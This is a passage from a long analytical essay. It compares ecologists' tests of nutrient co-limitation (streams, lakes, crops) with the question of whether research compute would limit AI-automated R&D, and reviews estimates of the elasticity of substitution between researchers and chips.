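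Streams have had less attention, partly because biologists assumed that water in contact with rock and soil would always carry enough metal. Costello, Akinnifesi and colleagues (2026), in *Anaemic Streams*, tested this assumption in the eastern United States. They fixed small cups to the beds of 52 streams and left them for 19 to 29 days. Each cup had a porous glass disc on which algae could grow. Some cups released one of eleven combinations of nitrogen, phosphorus, iron, zinc and other metals through the disc, and others released nothing. Storms, vandalism and burial ruined the experiment in 11 streams, and the samples from one more were lost on the way to the laboratory, leaving 40 streams for the main analysis.

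| Nutrient | Streams where it was limiting or co-limiting, of 40 | Streams that responded to it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 30 | 27 |
| Iron | 21 | 17 |
| Phosphorus | 20 | 14 |
| Zinc | 13 | 9 |

Costello and colleagues used the 2011 rules, including the 38.5 percent threshold and the exclusion of serial limitation, so their results are easier to compare with the older ones. Nitrogen and phosphorus were co-limiting in 13 of the streams, or about a third, which is close to the 28 percent from 2011. But the most common combination was nitrogen, phosphorus and iron, which were co-limiting in 16 streams. Independent co-limitation, the form that is inconsistent with the law of the minimum, was the most frequent form for every combination.

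Adding nitrogen and phosphorus together most often had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, while adding metals with nitrogen or phosphorus usually had less effect than the sum. Costello and colleagues point out that cells are built from nitrogen and phosphorus, whereas metals mostly help enzymes take up and process that material. Adding a metal can therefore help cells make better use of a scarce nutrient, which partly overlaps with the effect of adding more of that nutrient.

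These results make the older counts of "single limitation" and "no response" less certain, because a factorial experiment can find limits only among the inputs it tests. Costello and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 43 percent of fertilisation studies in streams found no response to nitrogen, phosphorus or both, and suggest that metals may have been limiting in some of those cases. Harpole and colleagues had made a similar point about their own figures, since most of their experiments tested only two nutrients.

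Iron limitation was also predictable. Of 15 streams that had relatively high dissolved phosphorus and received little nitrogen from the air, 14 were short of iron, and the other became short of it after nitrogen was added. Of 17 streams with the opposite conditions, only two were short of iron. Costello and colleagues got the cut-offs by fitting a model to these same streams, so some of this agreement is built in. But the link with phosphorus makes sense under either model of limitation, because a stream with plenty of one nutrient is more likely to be short of another.

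### Scanning a range of concentrations

A factorial experiment starts from one pair of nutrient concentrations and adds one dose of each nutrient, so its result depends on the starting concentrations and the doses. For example, a plant that follows the law of the minimum exactly might grow in soil with enough nutrient A for 10 units of growth and enough nutrient B for 30. A dose of A worth another 10 units raises growth to 20, and adding B as well changes nothing, so the result is single limitation. If the soil has enough B for only 15 units, the same dose of A raises growth to 15, and adding both doses raises it to 20. The 2011 rules classify this as serial limitation, although the plant is the same.

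Ecologists can instead vary each nutrient over many levels and measure growth at every combination. The table shows one row of such a scan for two of the formulas that describe limitation. Nutrient B stays at 2 units while A increases.

| Amount of A | Growth if only the scarcer nutrient counts | Growth if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.67 |
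| 8 | 2 | 3.2 |

Under the minimum function, growth rises in proportion to A and then abruptly levels off, while at σ = 0.5 the curve bends gradually and keeps rising. A single doubling of A from 2 to 4 barely separates the two, because the one-third rise at σ = 0.5 is below the 38.5 percent threshold and would count as no response. Five points make the difference in shape much easier to see.

In a second row, with B at 4 units, the corner under the minimum function moves from 2 to 4, because adding A now helps for longer before B runs short. Researchers can recognise serial limitation in a scan by this shift. Held and Manhart consider scans necessary for rigorously rejecting the law of the minimum and for telling true co-limitation from serial limitation.

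*Evolutionary implications of Liebig's law of the minimum* describes an experiment in which researchers grew the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* in twelve mixtures, combining four levels of nitrogen with three of magnesium. For each level of magnesium, they plotted population density against nitrogen. Where density rose with nitrogen, they took nitrogen to be the limit, and where the line was flat, they took it to be magnesium. This small grid was good enough for their aim, which was to find conditions with one clear limit. To detect co-limitation, they would also have had to check whether density rose with magnesium in the places where it was rising with nitrogen.

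To detect co-limitation, an experiment has to test resource levels in the right region. *Law of the Minimum Paradoxes* (2009) describes growth with two limits as a transition between two regimes that each have one limit. The transition zone is very narrow when organisms grow fast and wider when they grow slowly. An experiment on fast-growing microbes that tests widely spaced levels could miss the zone, making a tight bend in the growth curve look like a sharp corner.

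Spijkerman and colleagues ran something close to a scan on a single-celled green alga that lives in very acidic water. They kept 30 cultures, half at high carbon dioxide and half at low, and set a range of growth rates by replacing part of each culture every day. The nutrients left in the water were too dilute to measure, so they calculated the concentrations from the algae's uptake and composition. They then compared formulas using a standard score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. Multiplying the two Monod fractions scored −250, and the minimum function scored −245. By the usual conversion, that gap of 5 means the data support multiplication about twelve times as well as the minimum function.

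That is moderate evidence, and probably a little weaker than it looks, because the formulas had to predict growth rates from concentrations that were themselves calculated using those growth rates. Spijkerman and colleagues say they treated the fits with care for this reason. They also explain that the minimum function did nearly as well because phosphorus limited these algae much more strongly than carbon dioxide did, and the two formulas almost agree when one input is much scarcer than the other.

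In an enrichment experiment on the same alga, phosphorus alone raised growth 3.8-fold, carbon dioxide helped only in combination with phosphorus, and the two together raised growth 4.8-fold. This would count as serial limitation under the 2011 rules, with phosphorus first, but the model comparison favours co-limitation. The two methods can therefore disagree, although a gap of only 5 on the score is too small to conclude confidently that the four treatments gave the wrong answer.

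Spijkerman and colleagues also found a possible mechanism for co-limitation inside a single cell. Algae that could take up phosphorus quickly took up carbon dioxide slowly, and vice versa. They think the proteins that carry nutrients into the cell compete for room on its surface, where one type of nitrate carrier alone may occupy 8.5 percent of the area. If so, extra phosphorus lets a cell replace some of its phosphorus carriers with carbon dioxide carriers, so adding one nutrient partly relieves a shortage of the other.

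*Nutrient colimitation is a quantitative, dynamic property of microbial populations* (Held, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) reports co-limitation in genetically identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* under common laboratory conditions. A mixed community can respond to two nutrients simply because some of its species need one and some need the other, but this can't explain co-limitation in identical cells. The bacteria's growth rate and final yield were co-limited in different ways, so a test of one can't replace a test of the other.

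Held and Manhart find that data from the few laboratory studies that measured growth rates in enough detail generally go against the law of the minimum. Such studies are rare because researchers have to measure growth while the microbes are still very sparse, before they use up the nutrients. Scans are also a lot of work, since five levels of each of two nutrients make 25 combinations, or 75 cultures with three replicates of each, compared with 12 for a factorial experiment.

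Researchers have so far used scans, the stronger method, mostly on single species in artificial conditions. None of the 71 tests from natural habitats used a scan, so the figures for lakes, oceans and soils come from the weaker method. Held and Manhart would like to see scans of natural samples, even if researchers have to run fewer replicates to test more concentrations.

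## Why the test can give the wrong answer

Even with accurate measurements, a factorial experiment can point to the wrong model of limitation. The result depends on how much of each input the researchers add, whether they measure one organism or many together, how far the organism has already adjusted to its shortages, and how long they wait before measuring. An AI laboratory that ran the same test on researchers and compute could go wrong in the same four ways.

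### The size of the dose

Suppose two inputs are exactly balanced and output is 100. The table shows what the minimum function and the σ = 0.5 formula predict when the inputs double or triple.

| Treatment | Minimum function, doubled | σ = 0.5, doubled | Minimum function, tripled | σ = 0.5, tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First input | 100 | 133 | 100 | 150 |
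| Second input | 100 | 133 | 100 | 150 |
| Both | 200 | 200 | 300 | 300 |

Doubling the inputs gives the same result for the σ = 0.5 formula and the minimum function under the rules that ecologists use. At σ = 0.5, doubling either input alone raises output by a third, but a rise below 38.5 percent does not count as a response. So for both formulas only the joint treatment counts, which is the pattern of simultaneous co-limitation. Tripling the inputs produces independent co-limitation in the σ = 0.5 formula, which contradicts the law of the minimum, while the minimum function still does not respond to either input alone.

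The test's result also depends on the starting amounts. Suppose one input is twice as plentiful as the other, relative to need, and σ = 0.5. If output starts at 100, it rises to 150 when the scarcer input is doubled, 120 when the more plentiful one is doubled, and 200 when both are. Under the rules, this counts as single limitation, so one formula can produce three different classes. Harpole and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that plants may appear to have a single limit when they respond to several nutrients unequally.

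Raising the threshold makes this problem worse. Harpole and colleagues found that simultaneous co-limitation stays frequent even when only increases above 100 percent count as responses, and they take this as a sign of very strong synergy. But at σ = 0.5, if the inputs start out balanced, no amount of one input alone can raise output by more than 100 percent. An ecologist using that threshold would therefore never detect a response to a single nutrient in such a case.

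A class that changes with the dose or the starting amounts is the sign of this error. A laboratory is likely to make the error because its doses are often small and its measurements noisy. With balanced inputs and σ = 0.5, 10 percent more compute would raise research effort by just under 5 percent. METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic differ by far more than that, so nobody could see a 5 percent change. Managers might conclude that compute doesn't limit them when the trial was too small to show an effect. It would be safer to try several doses and report the size of each response with its margin of error.

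### Many organisms or projects measured as one

A group can be co-limited even if each of its members has a single limit. Danger, Daufresne and colleagues (2008), in *Does Liebig's law of the minimum scale up from species to communities?*, predicted this from a model of competing species and tested it on bacteria in small laboratory vessels. Species differ in the ratio of nutrients they need. As they compete, the mix shifts until the community needs nutrients in roughly the ratio the environment supplies, and it then uses up all of them.

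For example, suppose one species needs one unit of nitrogen and two of phosphorus for each unit of growth, and another needs two of nitrogen and one of phosphorus. With three units of each nutrient, either species alone could grow to 1.5 units and would leave some of one nutrient unused. Together they can reach 2 units and use up both nutrients. If someone adds one unit of nitrogen, the mix can shift towards the second species and the total can rise to about 2.3. Adding one unit of phosphorus instead can raise the total by the same amount. The community therefore grows more when either nutrient is added, although each species by itself would respond to only one of them.

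Danger and colleagues found that the adjustment depends on the community's diversity but can cover a wide range of nutrient ratios. They therefore question applying the law of the minimum to whole communities. Nearly all field evidence for co-limitation comes from such communities. Held and Manhart note that the tests on microbes in natural habitats always measured whole ecosystems, so they provide little or no information about single cells or species.

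Ecologists can sometimes see the separate limits. In Lake Tanganyika in East Africa, added iron stimulated cyanobacteria (photosynthetic bacteria also called blue-green algae) but not diatoms or green algae, according to *A Review of the Effect of Trace Metals on Freshwater Cyanobacterial Growth* (Facey, Apte and Mitrovic, 2019). Different parts of one lake can also have different limits. *Emergence of nutrient co-limitation through movement in stoichiometric meta-ecosystems* (Marleau, Guichard and Loreau, 2015) describes a lake where uneven groundwater gave each section its own limiting nutrient, so the lake as a whole could appear co-limited. It also presents a model of connected habitats with identical nutrient inputs and growth rules, including the minimum function. When nutrients and grazing animals moved quickly between habitats and algae moved slowly, the habitats settled into different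 states, and a simulated factorial experiment on the whole system indicated co-limitation.

Agricultural economists worked out the mathematics for crops. On small plots, fixed proportions often fit well. *A von Liebig Model for Water and Nitrogen Crop Response* (Grimm, Paris and Williams) compared a minimum-type model with the smooth curves other researchers had recommended for the same data. The minimum model did better for wheat, corn and cotton, and the comparison was inconclusive for silage and sugar beets. Economists who study whole farms, however, usually fit smooth curves. *Reconciling the von Liebig and Differentiable Crop Production Functions* (Berck and Helfand, 1988) showed that a minimum model can be right for small plots and a smooth curve for whole farms.

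Suppose every plant needs water and nitrogen in a fixed ratio, and the farmer spreads nitrogen evenly but the sprinklers deliver water unevenly. More nitrogen helps only the plants with water to spare. For the whole field, the gain from one more unit of nitrogen is

a × (share of the field where nitrogen is the limit)

where a is the gain on land that is short of nitrogen. As the farmer adds nitrogen, this share shrinks gradually, so the yield curve bends gradually instead of turning a corner. Its exact shape depends on how the water varies. If every amount of water within some range is equally common, the curve is quadratic. If most of the field is dry and a few patches are very wet, in the pattern that statisticians call a Pareto distribution, it is the Cobb–Douglas curve, which an economist would read as σ = 1. Berck and Helfand (1990) tested two such curves on data for corn.

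The smooth curve is a reasonable description of the field, but it doesn't show that a plant can replace water with nitrogen. Berck and Helfand cite calculations by Perrin in which a farmer who knew only the average soil made much higher profits by using the smooth curve than by assuming fixed proportions. Assuming fixed proportions did slightly better when the farmer knew each type of soil and could treat it separately.

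The same error could arise in a laboratory with many projects. Suppose there are 100 projects, each with an output equal to its researchers or its compute, whichever is smaller in suitable units. Half have one unit of researchers and two of compute, and the other half have the reverse. Total output is 100. Doubling either compute or researchers in every project raises it to 150, and doubling both raises it to 200. An economist who fitted the constant-elasticity formula to these figures would conclude that compute and researchers are perfect substitutes, although they are perfect complements in every project.

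A larger increase in compute would reveal the mistake. If the inputs were perfect substitutes, ten times the compute would raise output to 550, but here it stays at 150. Separate results for each project would also reveal it, because only half the projects would gain from more compute.

### Organisms and firms that have already adjusted

The imaginary laboratory could also reach an output of 150 without buying anything, by moving spare researchers and spare compute to the projects that lack them. Every project would then have 1.5 units of each, and more compute alone would add nothing. Reallocating the inputs would therefore change the test's result without changing the technology.

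Plants do something similar. Bloom, Chapin and Mooney argued in 1985, by analogy with firms, that a plant shifts effort towards getting whatever it lacks until all resources limit its growth about equally. Natural selection may have a similar effect over generations. Manhart argues in *Evolution of microbial growth dynamics* that it should generally drive populations of microbes towards co-limitation.

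This kind of adjustment can turn single limitation into co-limitation. Let a plant put a fraction e of its effort into taking up nitrogen and the rest into taking up phosphorus, and let growth follow the minimum function:

g = min( eN, (1 − e)P )

N and P are the supplies of the two nutrients. Growth is greatest when the two terms are equal, because otherwise the plant could gain by moving some effort to the smaller one. Solving for e and substituting gives

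g = 1 / (1/N + 1/P)

Apart from a constant factor, this is the σ = 0.5 formula. Such a plant follows the law of the minimum as long as its division of effort stays fixed, so a balanced plant doesn't grow any faster right after its nitrogen is doubled. Once it has moved effort from nitrogen to phosphorus, it grows a third faster. Real plants will match this only roughly, because the derivation assumes that effort moves freely and that uptake is proportional to it. But it shows how the same plant can fit the law of the minimum right after the nitrogen is doubled and the σ = 0.5 formula a month later.

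Firms that minimise costs also end up in balance. Berck and Helfand describe an efficient farmer who divides labour between watering and fertilising so that neither input is in excess, which they call operating on the "knife-edge". Both models therefore predict balance, so a laboratory's balanced budget can't show that one input replaces another.

For example, suppose every experiment needs one researcher-week, at $10,000, and 1,000 chip-hours, at $2,000 in total. A sensible laboratory buys the two in that ratio, so it spends a sixth of its budget on chips. If research instead followed a Cobb–Douglas function with a weight of one-sixth on compute, the laboratory would make the same purchases.

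A change in the price of chips would distinguish the two cases. If the price doubles, the laboratory with fixed proportions still buys 1,000 chip-hours for each researcher-week, and its spending on chips rises to 29 percent of its budget. The Cobb–Douglas laboratory halves its chip-hours per researcher-week and still spends a sixth of its budget on chips. An unexpected delivery of chips could also distinguish them, if someone measured output before the laboratory had time to rebalance. Output would rise at once with Cobb–Douglas but would not change at first with fixed proportions.

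### Immediate and long-run limitation

The input that limits growth this week may not be the one that limits it over ten years. Lake scientists have argued about this difference for decades because it affects how to clean up polluted water. Sewage, manure and fertiliser carry nitrogen and phosphorus into lakes, where these nutrients feed dense blooms of algae. When the algae die, their decay uses up oxygen, and fish may suffocate. Most scientists agree that both nutrients contribute to this process, called eutrophication, but they disagree about whether lakes can recover if people reduce only the phosphorus.

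The Canadian ecologist David Schindler was the leading advocate of controlling phosphorus alone. The main evidence for this approach comes from the Experimental Lakes Area in Ontario, where scientists fertilised entire lakes. *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes* (Schindler, 2012) cites estimates that reducing both nitrogen and phosphorus in the Baltic Sea would cost 3.1 billion euros, compared with 0.21 to 0.43 billion for phosphorus alone.

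The longest experiment began in 1969 in Lake 227, a five-hectare lake. Many North American scientists at the time thought that carbon might limit algae, and short tests on the lake's water showed a shortage of carbon. But carbon dioxide kept entering the lake from the air, and the algae multiplied until phosphorus limited them. *Eutrophication of lakes cannot be controlled by reducing nitrogen input* (Schindler, Hecky and colleagues, 2008) describes how the researchers then cut the nitrogen in the fertiliser in two steps while keeping phosphorus roughly constant.

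| Years | Nitrogen added (kg per year) | Phosphorus added (kg per year) | Nitrogen fixation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1974 | 249 to 308 | 21 to 25 | Negligible |
| 1975–1989 | 110 | 20 to 24 | Began within weeks of the first cut |
| 1990–2005 | 0 | 24 to 32 | Reached its highest recorded level in 2004–2005 |

The amount of algae did not differ significantly between the periods. Some cyanobacteria can fix nitrogen, turning nitrogen gas from the air into a form that living things can use. These species became common when the researchers cut the nitrogen supply. In any one year they provided only a small part of the nitrogen the algae needed. But the lake replaces its water only about every four years, so much of the fixed nitrogen sank with dead algae and later returned from the mud. Nitrogen therefore built up in the lake over several years.

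Nitrogen tests on Lake 227 would still have suggested the opposite. Schindler writes that scientists who visited in midsummer and added nutrients to bottles of its water would find extreme nitrogen limitation. By the usual reasoning, they would recommend cutting nitrogen pollution, even though nobody had added nitrogen to the lake for 22 years. Schindler makes the same objection to the large compilations of nutrient experiments, because combining many week-long tests doesn't show how a lake responds over the long term.

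The Lake 227 experiment used only one lake, and the lake's yearly average of algae ranged from 1,502 to 39,000 milligrams per cubic metre, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of nitrogen. The average was lowest in 1996. By then, pike that the researchers had introduced had wiped out the small fish, and tiny grazing animals multiplied and ate the algae.

But other lakes support the conclusion. In Lake 304, algae bloomed while researchers added phosphorus, nitrogen and carbon, declined when they stopped adding phosphorus but kept adding the other two, and bloomed again when they resumed the phosphorus. Schindler also lists more than 20 lakes and other waters that recovered after people reduced phosphorus, including Lake Erie, Lake Geneva and Lake Constance. Recovery can be slow because phosphorus stored in the mud keeps returning to the water. In a review of 35 cases, most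 lakes took 10 to 15 years to settle into a new state. An experiment that adds a nutrient therefore can't show how quickly a lake will respond when people reduce that nutrient.

*Controlling Eutrophication* (Conley, Paerl and colleagues, 2009), the best-known case for controlling both nutrients, argues that most coastal waters and many freshwater ones need reductions in nitrogen as well as phosphorus. Much of the argument concerns estuaries and coasts, where nitrogen-fixing cyanobacteria may be unable to make up a nitrogen shortage. Sulfate in salt water makes it harder for them to take up molybdenum, a metal they need to fix nitrogen, and small animals eat them before they can build up. In a press release, *Researchers Call for Nitrogen and Phosphorus Reductions to Combat Nutrient Pollution*, Conley adds that the limiting nutrient in a heavily polluted estuary can change with season and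 location.

Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether fixation can replace the missing nitrogen fast enough. Welch agrees with Schindler that only long whole-lake experiments are reliable, but points out that cyanobacteria grow slowly when they have to fix their own nitrogen, so the water must stay in the lake long enough for them to grow. Berggren, Sponseller and colleagues (2015) note in *Toward an ecologically meaningful view of resource stoichiometry in DOM-dominated aquatic systems* that fixation rates differ greatly between waters and seasons. Schindler responds by citing the brackish Stockholm Archipelago, where algae declined after sewage plants removed phosphorus, even though tests showed that nitrogen limited the algae in summer. But Schindler and colleagues advise caution in applying the lake results to estuaries.

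Later evidence hasn't settled the matter. According to IISD Experimental Lakes Area, a 2017 study by Higgins and colleagues extended the Lake 227 record to 46 years and again found that fixation kept the lake from responding to lower nitrogen inputs. On the other side, Shatwell and Köhler present a 37-year history of Lake Müggelsee in Germany as the kind of whole-lake evidence Schindler demanded. Inputs of both nutrients fell there, so their effects are harder to separate. *Experimental evidence of the role of nitrogen for eutrophication* (2024) reports that in a five-year experiment using large containers that imitate shallow lakes, changes in nitrogen supply had major effects on algae at every temperature tested. Containers leave out some of what happens in a lake, but the experiment ran far longer than the tests Schindler criticised.

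Water managers have moved towards controlling both phosphorus and nitrogen. Facey and colleagues write that reducing phosphorus has been the most widely adopted remedy since the 1970s, but that reducing nitrogen, or both, is now widespread too. The European Union requires reductions of both in the Baltic and other coastal waters. This shift doesn't show that Schindler was wrong about lakes like 227. The evidence for controlling phosphorus alone is strongest in fresh water that stays in place for years, and weaker where the water is salty or flows through quickly.

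Ecologists call the short-term limit "proximate" and the long-term one "ultimate". The two can differ in the same place. Marleau and colleagues give the example of Lake Erie, where nitrogen and phosphorus together limit algae during a bloom, while phosphorus controls how much the lake produces over the years. A response that grows, fades or reverses as an experiment continues is the sign that the two limits differ. They are also likely to differ if the system has its own source of the scarce input, as lakes do for nitrogen and carbon.

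A one-month trial at a laboratory might show that extra researchers speed up progress and extra chips do not. If AI then takes over more of the researchers' work, the shortage of researchers could ease without any hiring, and a fixed supply of chips could become the limit. The trial can't show whether AI labour will grow fast enough for that to happen, just as a bottle test can't measure how much nitrogen a lake will fix over a decade. The trial could also underestimate the value of extra chips if researchers had no time that month to plan experiments that would use them. And a trial that adds chips can't show what would happen if the laboratory lost some, because the laboratory would keep the algorithms it had already found.

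## Applying the test to researchers and research compute

No AI laboratory is known to have published the kind of trial that ecologists run, so most of the evidence about researchers and compute comes from what laboratories buy and how much they pay. Spending records can show roughly how much each input matters now. They are much weaker evidence about whether a fixed supply of chips would hold back an almost unlimited supply of AI researchers, and the one direct attempt to estimate this from laboratory data gives two opposite answers.

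### What laboratories buy

Staff and computing capacity are both growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Tadepalli uses a rate of about 2.4-fold a year for staff. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

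Researchers are hard to count. Company headcounts include people in sales and operations. Some economists instead count people who publish papers in the field, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that a narrow definition of the field leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas also drive progress, while a broad one includes too many people.

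Most research compute seems to go to experiments. The 2024 estimate for OpenAI put only about a tenth into final training runs. Epoch AI found that final training runs also took a minority of research and development compute at MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. In theory, a company that can learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments, but only MiniMax fits that idea, so the evidence from these three companies is inconclusive.

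AI labour is the fastest-growing input. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which reports the hundredfold rise in the share of research compute used to run coding models internally, also reports that agents' use of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) rose about 22-fold in the same six months. OpenAI cautions that neither figure measures research progress on its own. It doesn't give the current share of compute, but since a share can't exceed 100 percent, these coding models must have used 1 percent or less at the start.

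Outsiders can't calculate how research spending divides between people, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what laboratories spend on inference for research, and Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that laboratories report compute as a percentage of their total AI R&D spending. It rates this as highly feasible because companies already track these costs for budgets and taxes.

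### When a spending share equals an elasticity

Spending shares are useful because, under certain conditions, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity. Suppose a laboratory spends $60 million on compute and $40 million on researchers, and has divided the money to get as much research as possible. The last dollar spent on compute must then add as much research as the last dollar spent on researchers, because otherwise the laboratory could get more research by moving a dollar from one to the other.

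One percent more compute costs $600,000, and one percent more researchers cost $400,000. The extra compute therefore adds 1.5 times as much research as the extra researchers. If one percent more of both gives one percent more research effort, compute must contribute 0.6 percent and researchers 0.4 percent. These are the elasticities, and they match the spending shares.

Cunningham and colleagues use this rule to estimate how fast research effort grows, averaging the growth rates of its inputs weighted by their shares of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute made up the rest, and staff grew 2.4-fold a year and chips 3.3-fold, research effort grew just under threefold a year.

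The rule works only if managers know what each input is worth. If they don't, Cunningham and colleagues note, the spending shares show only what the firm believes the inputs are worth. The rule also fails when researchers and chips must be used in fixed proportions. In that case, a laboratory that already has the right balance gains nothing from more chips alone, however much it spends on them.

Even when the rule holds, it applies only to small changes. It doesn't show what would happen if AI labour grew a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same, which is the case people disagree about.

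### The compute-bottleneck objection and Davidson's replies

Many people doubt that AI could keep speeding up its own development without more chips. Tom Davidson of Forethought describes their objection before answering it. Researchers need compute to run the experiments that show which ideas work. Abundant AI labour could make better use of the chips, but only up to a point. After that, the supply of chips would limit the pace of research, and progress would slow because each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last.

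A numerical version of the objection borrows an elasticity of substitution from another part of the economy. Epoch AI used an estimate of about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research had the same elasticity and equal weights, even unlimited AI labour could make progress only about six times as fast as today. Other economic estimates run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the limit between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

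Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher elasticity in AI research. The economic estimates often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, so applying them to a thousandfold change extrapolates far beyond the data. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because people invent ways of working that use more of whatever is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work like this in days or weeks.

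The estimates also count workers without accounting for workers becoming smarter or faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as a lab's best researcher instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times faster.

The most direct replies are about experiments. Better researchers could choose more useful experiments, stop unpromising ones early, and run smaller ones whose results they extrapolate to large models. Experiments could also need less compute. If algorithms became twice as efficient, the same chips could run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability.

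A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs matter, and that laboratories can't run more of those without more chips. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments laboratories can run has already fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute. If these experiments were a bottleneck, Davidson argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

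This is good evidence against a strict limit set by large experiments, but weaker evidence against a partial one. Laboratories hired very quickly late in that period, and the new researchers may have made up for the growing scarcity of large experiments. If so, progress would have been faster with more researchers and more large experiments.

Davidson's best guess is that σ is between about 0.83 and 1. This estimate depends heavily on a judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that a ceiling below ten times today's pace is implausible and one below thirty times is somewhat implausible. Davidson concludes that compute is unlikely to block an acceleration in its early stages, because values in this range give similar predictions until labour has grown about a hundred-thousandfold. But with equal weights, a thousandfold increase in labour already gives about three times as much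 research effort at σ = 1 as at σ = 0.83.

### How much compute better experiments save

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much compute a researcher can save by choosing experiments well. It contains eight open-ended AI research problems, on topics such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The AI model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each run could use one chip for up to 40 hours. Human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each problem served as the standard.

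They express skill as a multiple of compute. If an expert needs 40 chip-hours to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. OpenAI's older model o1 had a multiplier of 0.07.

This supports Davidson's reply about better-chosen experiments. If good judgement has the same effect as extra chips, improving judgement raises the limit that a fixed number of chips puts on research, even if researchers and experiments combine in strict proportions. The limit stops rising once each experiment gives about as much information as it can.

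Jaffe and Sherburn also increased the amount of thinking while keeping the chip budget the same. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier rose across four settings. In the highest, the model had to keep thinking while its experiments ran, and its multiplier was 1.38 times that of the next-highest setting, at 53 percent more total cost. The interval for this ratio, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes no gain. The comparison resembles the treatment in a factorial experiment that adds labour and keeps compute the same.

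Predicting results would save compute too, since an experiment doesn't need to be run if its result is already clear. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments and compared them with a simple guess that the next score would equal the last. The models closed about half the gap between that guess's error and the error that random variation makes unavoidable.

It's unclear how much of this applies inside a laboratory. The problems had clear, quick scores, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from Opus 5.0 on four of them, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. That comparison puts the model at a disadvantage, because the human experts had seen the scoring method, and with only four problems the drop could be due to chance. They also had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by originality, and it found none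 with a component new to the research literature, though the human submissions contained none either.

The savings are also harder to interpret for two other reasons. First, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the models' final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months. These can both be true if scores rise slowly late in a run, because a slightly better result can then be worth many hours of compute. Second, the multiplier measures time on a single chip, so a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time, not with half the chips. The difference matters because more time allows more rounds of learning from results, while more chips only allow more experiments in each round.

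### Estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the laboratories' choices. They used 27 observations, each for one firm in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on changes in prices over this period, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. Laboratories should have responded by using much more compute per researcher if the two are good substitutes, while the ratio should have changed little if they are strong complements.

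Let K be research compute, H the number of employees, w the average wage and r the price of a unit of compute. A laboratory that minimises its costs follows

ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r)

so σ is the slope of the line that relates compute per employee to relative prices. Whitfill and Wu estimate it at 2.58, which makes compute and labour close substitutes.

Their other version assumes that what researchers need is experiments at the scale of the largest models. Let T be the compute a laboratory uses for training. The number of such experiments it can afford is proportional to K/T, so each one becomes more expensive as models grow. The equation becomes

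ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T

and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean fixed proportions. In Whitfill and Wu's model, explosive improvement without more chips is plausible if σ is above 1 and unlikely if it is below 1, so the choice between the two versions matters a great deal.

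The data can't settle that choice because they contain no separate measurements of research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every firm in every year, so K is always T/3. They call K the coarsest of their variables.

In the version with frontier-scale experiments, this assumption partly determines the result. Putting T/3 in place of K gives

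ln T − ln H = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T

Training compute now appears on both sides. Cancelling it leaves

ln H = constant − σ ln(w/r) + σ ln T

Research compute no longer appears in the equation. The number of frontier-scale experiments, K/T, is assumed to be a third in every year, so the data can't show how laboratories changed it. The estimate of −0.10 only means that, for a given amount of training compute, laboratories did not employ fewer people when people became more expensive relative to compute. That could be because researchers are hard to replace, or because firms that were hiring quickly had to offer higher wages.

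The last equation contains σ twice, which allows a rough check. If σ were zero, headcount would not grow with training compute. But staff numbers have recently grown about 2.4-fold a year, and training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If the two σs are equal, as they are in the model, these rates imply a σ of at least about 0.5. The calculation is approximate and mixes different periods, but it shows that the near-zero estimate depends on letting the two σs differ.

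A wrong ratio of research to training compute does no harm as long as it stays the same. If the true ratio were nine instead of a third, every value of ln K would rise by the same amount, which changes the constant and not the slope. It can even differ between firms, because Whitfill and Wu give each firm its own constant. This is fortunate, since the estimate that a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs in 2024 does imply a ratio of about nine. (The two sources may define training differently.)

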